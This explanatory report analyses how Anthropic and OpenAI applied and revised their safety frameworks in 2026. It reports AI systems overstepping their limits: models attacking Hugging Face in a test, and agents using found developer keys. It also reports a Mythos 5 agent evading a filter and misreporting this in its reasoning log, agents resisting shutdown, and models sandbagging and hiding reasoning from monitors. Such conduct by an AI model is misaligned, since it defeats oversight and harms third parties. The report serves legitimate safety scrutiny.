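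thezvi, in a companion post of the same name, quotes two more employees. Sam Bowman said the company had misjudged how favorable the political environment would be by 2026. Drake Thomas prefers version 3.0 but felt something like grief for the spirit of the first policy. He conceded that many employees, himself among them, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and called this "pretty poor judgement". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied to TIME that the change was a U-turn and said it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models.

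Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, and version 2.2 already had an exception for careless competitors. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and by Karnofsky's account Anthropic withdrew its promise because that time was approaching. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025, so the doubts about Opus 4.6 did not prompt it. According to Habryka, a pause ultimately depended on whether the company's leaders thought it was a good idea.

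Habryka nevertheless thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, as long as people held the company to account for breaking its promise. thezvi also credited Anthropic for admitting the change early instead of waiting until a model made this unavoidable.

Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but became more positive as they studied the policy. In their view, Anthropic had three choices. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency, the option they prefer. They note that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place, and they value the reports on internal models.

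Their preference rests partly on a belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. If there was a fair chance it would have paused, the public lost more than they suggest. They acknowledge that a pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment will not get the same reaction. Chris Painter of METR had a similar worry, telling TIME that without clear thresholds the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

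Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding the transparency. They wanted Anthropic to bind itself further in ways that would add little burden, such as requiring board approval to release any model above a set level of ability. They write that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework" until outside review becomes normal.

### Claude Mythos Preview

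Anthropic first applied the new policy to Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not make generally available. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That ability could help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to selected organizations for defensive work, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

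Anthropic writes in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". A commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* considers whether the footnote means that the policy failed to stop a dangerous release or that it was never meant to cover this kind of danger. Both readings can be true, since none of the four thresholds concerns cyberattacks. The February rewrite did not create this gap, because Version 2.2 had no cyber threshold either and listed the subject only as one under assessment.

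Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it had found evidence of danger, as a company would under a rule-in standard, but no rule required it to. The restriction was stronger than any that a framework had produced for the models of 2025 and early 2026. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself in advance. But customers and competitors could not have predicted the decision from the policy, and nothing in the policy would have prevented Anthropic from leaving the model unrestricted.

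On the risks the policy does cover, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Its evidence was less comfortable than that sounds:

- **Known weapons.** Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold. The median expert who tried the model gave it 2 out of 4 for usefulness, a score Anthropic had said would be a meaningful sign of the ability. It applied its classifiers and access controls, so the answer mattered less.
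- **New weapons.** No expert gave the model a 4, and Anthropic would have taken this threshold as plausibly crossed only if at least a third of them had. It judged that the risk would stay low even with a general release, "with substantial uncertainty".
- **Sabotage.** Anthropic rated the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models.
- **AI research.** The model had improved faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI-accelerated research, and held its conclusion with less confidence than for any previous model.

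In the virus protocol trial that Anthropic had also run on Opus 4.6, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures. That was low enough to cross the old alarm threshold of 4.5, but not the new one of 1.8. Anthropic might have struggled to make an affirmative case for this model on new weapons and AI research, but under version 3 it could report its doubts and go ahead.

Critics also questioned whether Anthropic had published its analysis on time. It had put an early version of the model into internal use on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review that it had not required for any earlier model. The analysis appeared 42 days later, with the April announcement. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that this was probably too late, because version 3.0 required an analysis when Anthropic "publicly" deployed a model and some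 partners had already used this one for several weeks. A commenter replied that a public deployment naturally means one that members of the public can use, in which case the duty had not arisen.

The post is more tentative about internal use. Version 3.0 gave Anthropic 30 days for the analysis, starting when it determined that the model posed significant additional risks, but set no deadline for that determination. Both disputes come from undefined terms, and version 3.4 still does not define a public deployment or set that deadline. The first full report that Anthropic is known to have published after the announcement is its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, about four months later.

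### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Most of the changes were small, but the changes to two thresholds affect what counts as proof.

The first was for new weapons. Version 3.0 covered models that could "significantly help" well-supported teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading, many models already gave significant help, because they made such teams more productive in general. It had meant help closer to constant access to a world-leading expert. Version 3.3, in May, therefore requires that the model can replace scarce experts, which makes the threshold harder to meet. It also lowers the necessary damage to about that of COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to meet. The new wording describes the danger better, but Anthropic had interpreted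 the old wording in its own favor seven weeks before correcting it.

The second threshold was for AI research. In February, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. By July there were two ways to cross it. Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or Anthropic could "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The word "expect" mattered later in 2026, when Anthropic used a forecast to conclude that the threshold had been met.

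Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test. In Anthropic's example, if progress normally multiplies effective compute by 9 each year, doubling the rate means multiplying it by 81, which is two years' growth in one. Version 3.4 does not count a doubling that only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI tools, and the tools bring it back up to 9, the threshold is not crossed because the overall pace has not changed. Anthropic reasons that the trend would then probably continue instead of accelerating. The threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and Anthropic admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

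Version 3.1, in April, had added that Anthropic might pause even where none of its promises about competitors applied, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". In the spring, thezvi had promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a real cost to itself.

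## July to December 2026: OpenAI's first Critical model

By mid-2026, no OpenAI model had reached Critical, the higher of the two thresholds in the company's framework. In August, OpenAI began to suspect that Astra, a model still in development, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, which would make it Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI was already tightening control of its research computers because other models had attacked a real company during a test.

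### An attack before any release

Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI startup, without human direction. The models, which did not include Astra, were taking a test of hacking ability at the time.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework barely covers such a case. Below the Critical level, the framework requires most safeguards before a release or a large internal rollout, so a capability test doesn't trigger them. Yet a test can be riskier than a release, because testers use a version that almost never refuses and has the best available tools. A company that waits for the result before adding protection has none in place during the test.

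OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the attack, judging by tests the company ran afterwards. But the model that escaped had no monitoring at all, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had in effect applied a rule-in standard to its own research, watching closely only where it already expected danger.

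OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company changed. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It also began to isolate risky work so that one compromised program could not reach the internet by itself. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had been selling before Astra, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) and all tests that involve tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running those models.

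After a highest-priority monitoring alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This applies a rule-out standard to a single piece of work, but OpenAI's framework has never included an equivalent rule for releasing a model.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding about Astra | What it paused or allowed |
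|---|---|---|
| July, after the attack | None yet | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | "May meet" Critical | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with many other tasks |
| 28 August | No new finding announced | Restarted a large run that it had held back |
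| 1 September | Meets Critical | Found the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Meets Critical | Released the model, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted |

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it had reached its first finding the night before, based on several days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. It gave no scores. The second August announcement described the evidence as still preliminary.

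By September, Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score could mean that the answers were in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the host computer, and combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

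That is strong evidence, though it doesn't quite match the definition, which calls for "many" systems. The published examples come from only a handful. OpenAI judged the evidence as a whole instead of requiring proof of every word of the definition. People who wanted to restrict the model therefore had to prove less than they would have under a strict rule-in standard.

Restrictions on Astra therefore began on suspicion, more than three weeks before OpenAI said the model was Critical. The earlier two-week pause was in response to an actual attack.

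It is less clear whether the framework required OpenAI to act on suspicion. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". Version 2 of the framework requires safeguards during development if a model "reaches" Critical or is forecast to do so. OpenAI's wording, "cannot rule out", is weaker than either condition. OpenAI used the same words for GPT-5.3-Codex in February, when it added safeguards that its framework did not clearly require.

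Version 2 also advises halting further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. On 7 August it listed stricter controls, paused the work that did not meet them, and let the rest continue. By the time it announced that Astra was Critical, it had decided that the safeguards were good enough, so the advice to halt never took full effect. Applying the controls early was plainly better than waiting for proof, and OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But nobody outside the company learned what it would do with a model that was certainly Critical and lacked adequate safeguards.

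### What OpenAI had to show before release

OpenAI had to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the same standard it applies to High models. It said Astra could cause such harm if attackers used it or if the model took harmful actions that nobody had authorized. Unauthorized actions are a danger inside the company as well as outside. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the framework requires safeguards even for internal use of a model like this one. Staff could not use a version of Astra until it had passed a set of alignment tests, and OpenAI then limited its use for an initial period.

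OpenAI defended against attackers with trained refusals, automated classifiers and later review of accounts. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would still get past the refusals at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10), and the classifiers or account review would then have to catch the attack. OpenAI announced that the safeguards were sufficient while a new round of red-teaming was still under way, which suggests that it did not expect the results to change its conclusion.

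OpenAI also restricted who could use the most dangerous abilities. A small group of testers got advanced cybersecurity access first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own weaknesses.

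The evidence about unauthorized actions was more novel. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack and placed tempting targets around them, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked its action.

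These results are good, but they show only that the tests found no failures, and OpenAI's September announcement did not give the number of tests. If there were 50, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%. The model might also have recognized the tests. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to say that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It added that readers should weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, signs that the model knew when it was being tested, and the limits of monitoring.

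OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors. OpenAI had seen this mainly when it instructed the model to evade them. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. That could mean Astra behaved better, but if the flags depended on its written reasoning, some of the drop could also come from Astra revealing less.

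OpenAI based the release of its first Critical model on an argument with two main supports, one of which its own research had weakened. It acknowledged this and said it regarded alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. The argument may well have been good enough, but without a figure for acceptable risk, a reader of the system card can't tell what evidence would have been too weak to justify release.

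### A second pause, and no new framework

Three weeks after the release, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed several incidents from the summer. Agents gathering information from federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. Some had found developer keys that gave access to Department of Education data, and others had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. None appeared to have disclosed anything secret.

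Version 2 does not provide for a pause like this one, which was prompted by misbehavior rather than a new level of ability. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but OpenAI did not say what would make it confident or who else would have to agree.

OpenAI had already announced in August that it would change its rules. It wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and promised, without giving a date, to "evolve" the document to cover safeguards in training as well as deployment.

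OpenAI appears not to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, which would leave version 2, from April 2025, in force. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical, it linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to its announcement of version 2. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, reports that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, stops the work automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, and can halt a research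 model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures address the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, but they are not in OpenAI's framework, so the company can drop them without revising it.

There is also some doubt about who prepares the evidence. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

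### The framework written for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has a somewhat different standard of proof. It describes how the company meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It doesn't replace the older framework, which OpenAI says "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

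The new document has three tiers for each main risk. The top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. But the document sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in version 2. The document also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, although OpenAI describes most of its approach to these as exploratory.

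OpenAI writes that "out of an abundance of caution" it has treated models as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached". It gives this as an example of the safety margins it uses in deciding whether to accept a risk. This is close to the default rule that Anthropic had written in 2024 and dropped three months earlier, but Anthropic had promised that it "would act" as though such a model were over the threshold, while OpenAI reports that it has done so. A regulator could ask whether OpenAI uses appropriate margins, but would have trouble showing that the company had to treat the next doubtful model the same way.

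A second passage goes further than version 2. For models within its scope, OpenAI documents "a justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", including foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. The passage applies whether or not a model crosses a threshold, so even a model that failed its weapons tasks fifty times would need a justification. The critics of 2025 had asked for roughly this.

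How demanding this is depends on what OpenAI counts as acceptable, and OpenAI gives no number. It promises to write down the justification but doesn't promise to publish it. The document's scope is also narrow. It applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal use only "in some cases", when the risk comes from a model that circumvents oversight. A test like the one in July might fall within that exception, but the wording leaves this unclear.

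### Proof before the next limit

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a rule for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. The piece argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, should become relative to humans. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Under the proposal, moving past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026).

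On its face, this is a rule-out standard, and its default is that a developer that cannot demonstrate enough may not go further. The standard differs from OpenAI's own framework in three ways.

- **Timing.** Under version 2, Astra's hacking skill came first and most of its protections followed. Under the proposal, the demonstration would come before the model gets more capable.
- **What the threshold measures.** Version 2 lists particular dangers. The proposal would limit general ability, so it could also catch a danger that nobody had thought to list.
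- **Who is bound.** OpenAI wants every leading developer to follow the same rules, so that a careful company does not fall behind. It says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

OpenAI suggests measuring general ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" it has, and would use it alongside other tests.

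Perplexity has the advantage that developers can track it during training. But Pachocki admits that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as chain-of-thought reasoning (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Those gains are large, and OpenAI's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, the kind of training the company paused in the summer. A company could therefore stay under a perplexity limit and still make its models much more dangerous. Outsiders also can't check the scores OpenAI has published so far, because it calculated them on its own private code.

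OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, when it should take effect, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. It also does not mention governments, although OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for national and international standards in September. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause of his own and published proposals for legislation. Downes calls OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a fair description of the present, since no company has to do anything differently yet. A duty to demonstrate safety in advance would be a real limit if someone other than the developer judged the demonstration. Otherwise, the word "sufficient" gives the developer as much discretion as "sufficiently minimize" does in version 2.

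OpenAI does say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Astra had gotten worse on that measure. Version 2 allowed OpenAI to weigh that finding against its evidence of better alignment and release the model, but under the rule it now proposes, the same finding might have been a reason to stop.

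## August to December 2026: Anthropic's Risk Report and a threshold met by forecast

Between OpenAI's first and second findings about Astra, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, in which it argued at length that its own best models were unlikely to turn against the people using them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the report to 14 August and its coverage to 15 July. The two strongest models covered are Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 but had no plans to sell.

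The main section deals with sabotage, the subject of Anthropic's earlier reports on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic lists eight ways a model could commit sabotage. A model could hold back effort on safety research or actively spoil it, plant backdoors in code, or poison the data that trains its successors. It could copy itself out of the company or keep running unnoticed inside it. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

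### Eight claims

Anthropic sorts naturally arising misalignment into three kinds. For each, it multiplies three quantities, which are roughly the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do if nobody intervened, and the chance that nobody would stop it in time.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if unchecked | Chance of failing to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
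| Unknown, severe, and present in most situations ("pervasive") | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, and present only in some situations ("context-dependent") | Low expected harm overall (Claim 4) | Part of Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Anthropic can admit that its models misbehave and still call the risk low, because it treats risk as the product of several factors, which is small if any one of them is small enough.

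Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1, which is not in the table. In it, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's tests and monitoring. A misaligned model that lacked these capabilities would leave traces, so the absence of traces is evidence that a model is safe, but it proves very little if Claim 1 is false.

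One incident from the document is evidence both for and against Claim 1. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic told a Mythos 5 agent to extract data from a web page but forbade it to use the internet. After a filter blocked its first attempt, the agent split the address into fragments that the filter would not recognize, and in its reasoning log it described this second attempt as a harmless connection test. Researchers had to decode the model's internal processing to confirm that it was deliberately looking for a way around the rule. They caught it, which supports Claim 1, but the innocent explanation in the log, which a monitor would normally read, is evidence against it.

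For Claim 2, Anthropic argues that the misalignment it knows about comes from models trying too hard to finish a task and would not lead to catastrophe. In another case that IT之家 describes, several Mythos 5 agents shared files, tools and usage limits while solving math problems. They began shutting down their competitors and trying to avoid being shut down themselves. That behavior fits Anthropic's explanation, but the explanation is only partly reassuring, because a model with a harmless goal can still do serious damage while pursuing it.

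Claim 2 also had a gap. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models gained access to three real computer systems during hacking tests, and on 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 in a test of its own. Anthropic published the claim before it had read the transcripts of the British incident. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

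### What "somewhat unlikely" adds up to

Claim 3, that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behavior, has four supporting arguments:

- **Earlier models (3.1).** Anthropic trained them in similar ways and never saw misalignment of this kind, so it is "unlikely" in the new ones.
- **Deliberate attempts (3.2).** Researchers have managed to train models to be pervasively misaligned, but those models misbehaved openly, and ordinary training should not produce the same result. This makes the danger "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic became less confident of the argument after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.
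- **The training itself (3.3).** Anthropic considers it "somewhat unlikely" that the methods it used on these models produced such misalignment, because signs of it would probably have appeared during training.
- **The alignment assessment (3.4).** Anthropic checked whether its tests still work on a model that knows it is being tested, and found nothing that pointed to pervasive misalignment. This makes the danger "unlikely".

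None of these phrases sets a numerical limit on probability. In ordinary English, "somewhat unlikely" could describe a one-in-three chance. By contrast, fifty trials without a failure put an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate. The regulatory scheme that Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 had limits as low as 1 in 100,000.

Four weak arguments can together make a strong one if they are independent. If "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and a reader starts at 50%, the four arguments multiply the odds of hidden pervasive misalignment by 0.25, 0.54, 0.54 and 0.25. That brings the probability down to about 1.8%, which can fairly be called "very unlikely".

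But the first and last arguments depend on Claim 1, since a model that could hide its goals would have passed those checks anyway. Without those two arguments, the chance is about 22%. If Claim 1 has a 10% chance of being wrong, the overall chance is about 4%, and more than half of that comes from the cases where Claim 1 fails. These numbers are invented, but with any similar ones, most of the total would still come from those cases. More tests of the model's behavior would therefore add little compared with better evidence about what the model can hide.

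For Claim 4, Anthropic uses weaker versions of the same arguments, because misalignment that appears only in certain situations is easier to miss. It adds that a model would have to get many things right in a row to turn such misalignment into a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough to do this.

For Claim 5, Anthropic reverses that reasoning. It argues that a model attempting sabotage inside the company would probably try more than once. Monitors would cover some of these attempts and catch at least one, and staff would then fix the problem. Anthropic treats irreversible acts, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, separately, but it expects to stop these too. It considers use by outside customers less dangerous than use by its own staff, because customers give models fewer chances to do this kind of damage. Under Claim 6, Anthropic considers itself only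 "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if a model's misalignment were both hidden and pervasive, and it relies mainly on no such model existing.

The last two claims cover what the multiplication leaves out. Claim 7 is that the list of eight pathways is good enough, mostly because Anthropic thought hard and found no others. Claim 8 is that someone is unlikely to have built in misalignment on purpose, since that would take both the skill to evade monitoring and an unusual motive.

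Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, discloses a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the set that contained it. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The incident bears on Claim 5, but it isn't a direct failure of the monitoring in that claim, because the model had been told that it was in a simulation and the break-in happened in an outside partner's test. Even so, a real intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months because nobody had checked the relevant transcripts, and Anthropic did not know about it when it published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in February.

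### The verdict and who checked it

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. It later attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents in hacking tests. Most of the limitations Anthropic lists are ways its central claims could fail. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, develop them suddenly as they grow, or recognize tests more often than it thinks. Context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

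Anthropic makes an affirmative argument here, stating what it believes about its models' goals, explaining why, and showing where the argument could be challenged. Critics would have much less to work with if a company only reported clean tests. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and had been skeptical of such reports, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong about them, because Anthropic disclosed alarming things that it could have kept to itself. But Anthropic concludes that the risk is "low", while its recommendations for the industry call for a strong argument that a model "will not" carry out sabotage. Whether "low" meets that standard depends on how much risk is acceptable, and the policy doesn't set a limit.

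The outside check was limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the text of Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. The company also included a review by Claude, which is weak evidence about whether Claude is hiding something.

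The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also got worse, for a simpler reason. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, from May 2025, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on about 133 million conversations with Anthropic's contractors. Any argument that the classifiers work therefore did not apply to those conversations. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Anthropic had activated these safeguards for Opus 4 because it could not rule out the danger.

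### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The report also had to address AI research, where Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It rated the risk low, with less confidence than before. As ai.rud.is notes, Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy to be very informative.

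METR had seen the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

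The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and nobody can measure research speed that precisely. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single score, using its own version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed. METR analyzed those scores in the autumn and found that they had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks, and that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

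With evidence like this, the answer depends on who has to prove what. A figure of 1.97 is not enough to show that the pace has doubled, but Anthropic can't show that it hasn't either, since it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor." Under the default rule that Anthropic dropped in February, that statement should have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed in August, but it had no such effect under the new policy.

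METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it "plausible that they had crossed" the threshold by then. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it. METR had been more critical of the February report, writing that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on that report's evidence alone, and that it agreed only because of later evidence (METR, 2026). By the autumn, METR could examine Anthropic's internal data itself, so it depended less on what Anthropic chose to put in the report.

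### Evidence that arrives late

A rule-in standard works only if there is evidence of a danger before the danger occurs. Evidence about the pace of research comes late, which is a problem for Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds.

Suppose AI doubles a company's pace on 1 January, and the company measures pace by averaging the previous twelve months. In July the average is only 1.5 times the old pace, because half of those months came before the change. It doesn't reach 2 until the following January. By then, on Anthropic's figures, effective compute would have grown 81-fold instead of 9-fold. The real delay would be longer, because benchmark scores come from finished models, which are based on earlier research.

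Apart from the problems of measurement, the threshold is also late because researchers must become much more than twice as fast before a company's overall progress doubles. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power. If computing power grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding new methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, the speed of discovery grows only with the square root of the research work, so the work has to increase four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, and Cotra guesses that the work would currently have to increase about ten times.

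Anthropic's staff reported something similar in informal polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Self-reports like these are weak evidence, as METR noted. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded on 6 November that the threshold "has already been crossed". If Cotra is even roughly right, automation could have transformed the work inside a company well before the company officially declared the threshold crossed.

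### Three filings and a system card

By then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared the versions of the relevant paragraph.

| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote about the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | First prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had already failed to notice one in time, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
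| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | It did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible because the system card covers one model, which Anthropic did not think was close to replacing its research staff, while the filing covers the company's pace across models. The policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it will "observe or expect". Anthropic made its finding "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and specifically not on what it had observed from current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as over the threshold.

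The word "expect" is a sensible way to deal with evidence that arrives late. It let Anthropic act in November, whereas a rule requiring an observed doubling might have led to months of argument over the 1.97 figure. Whoever claims there is a danger still bears the burden of proof, but can now meet it with a forecast. OpenAI's 2023 framework had already allowed forecasts to be used this way.

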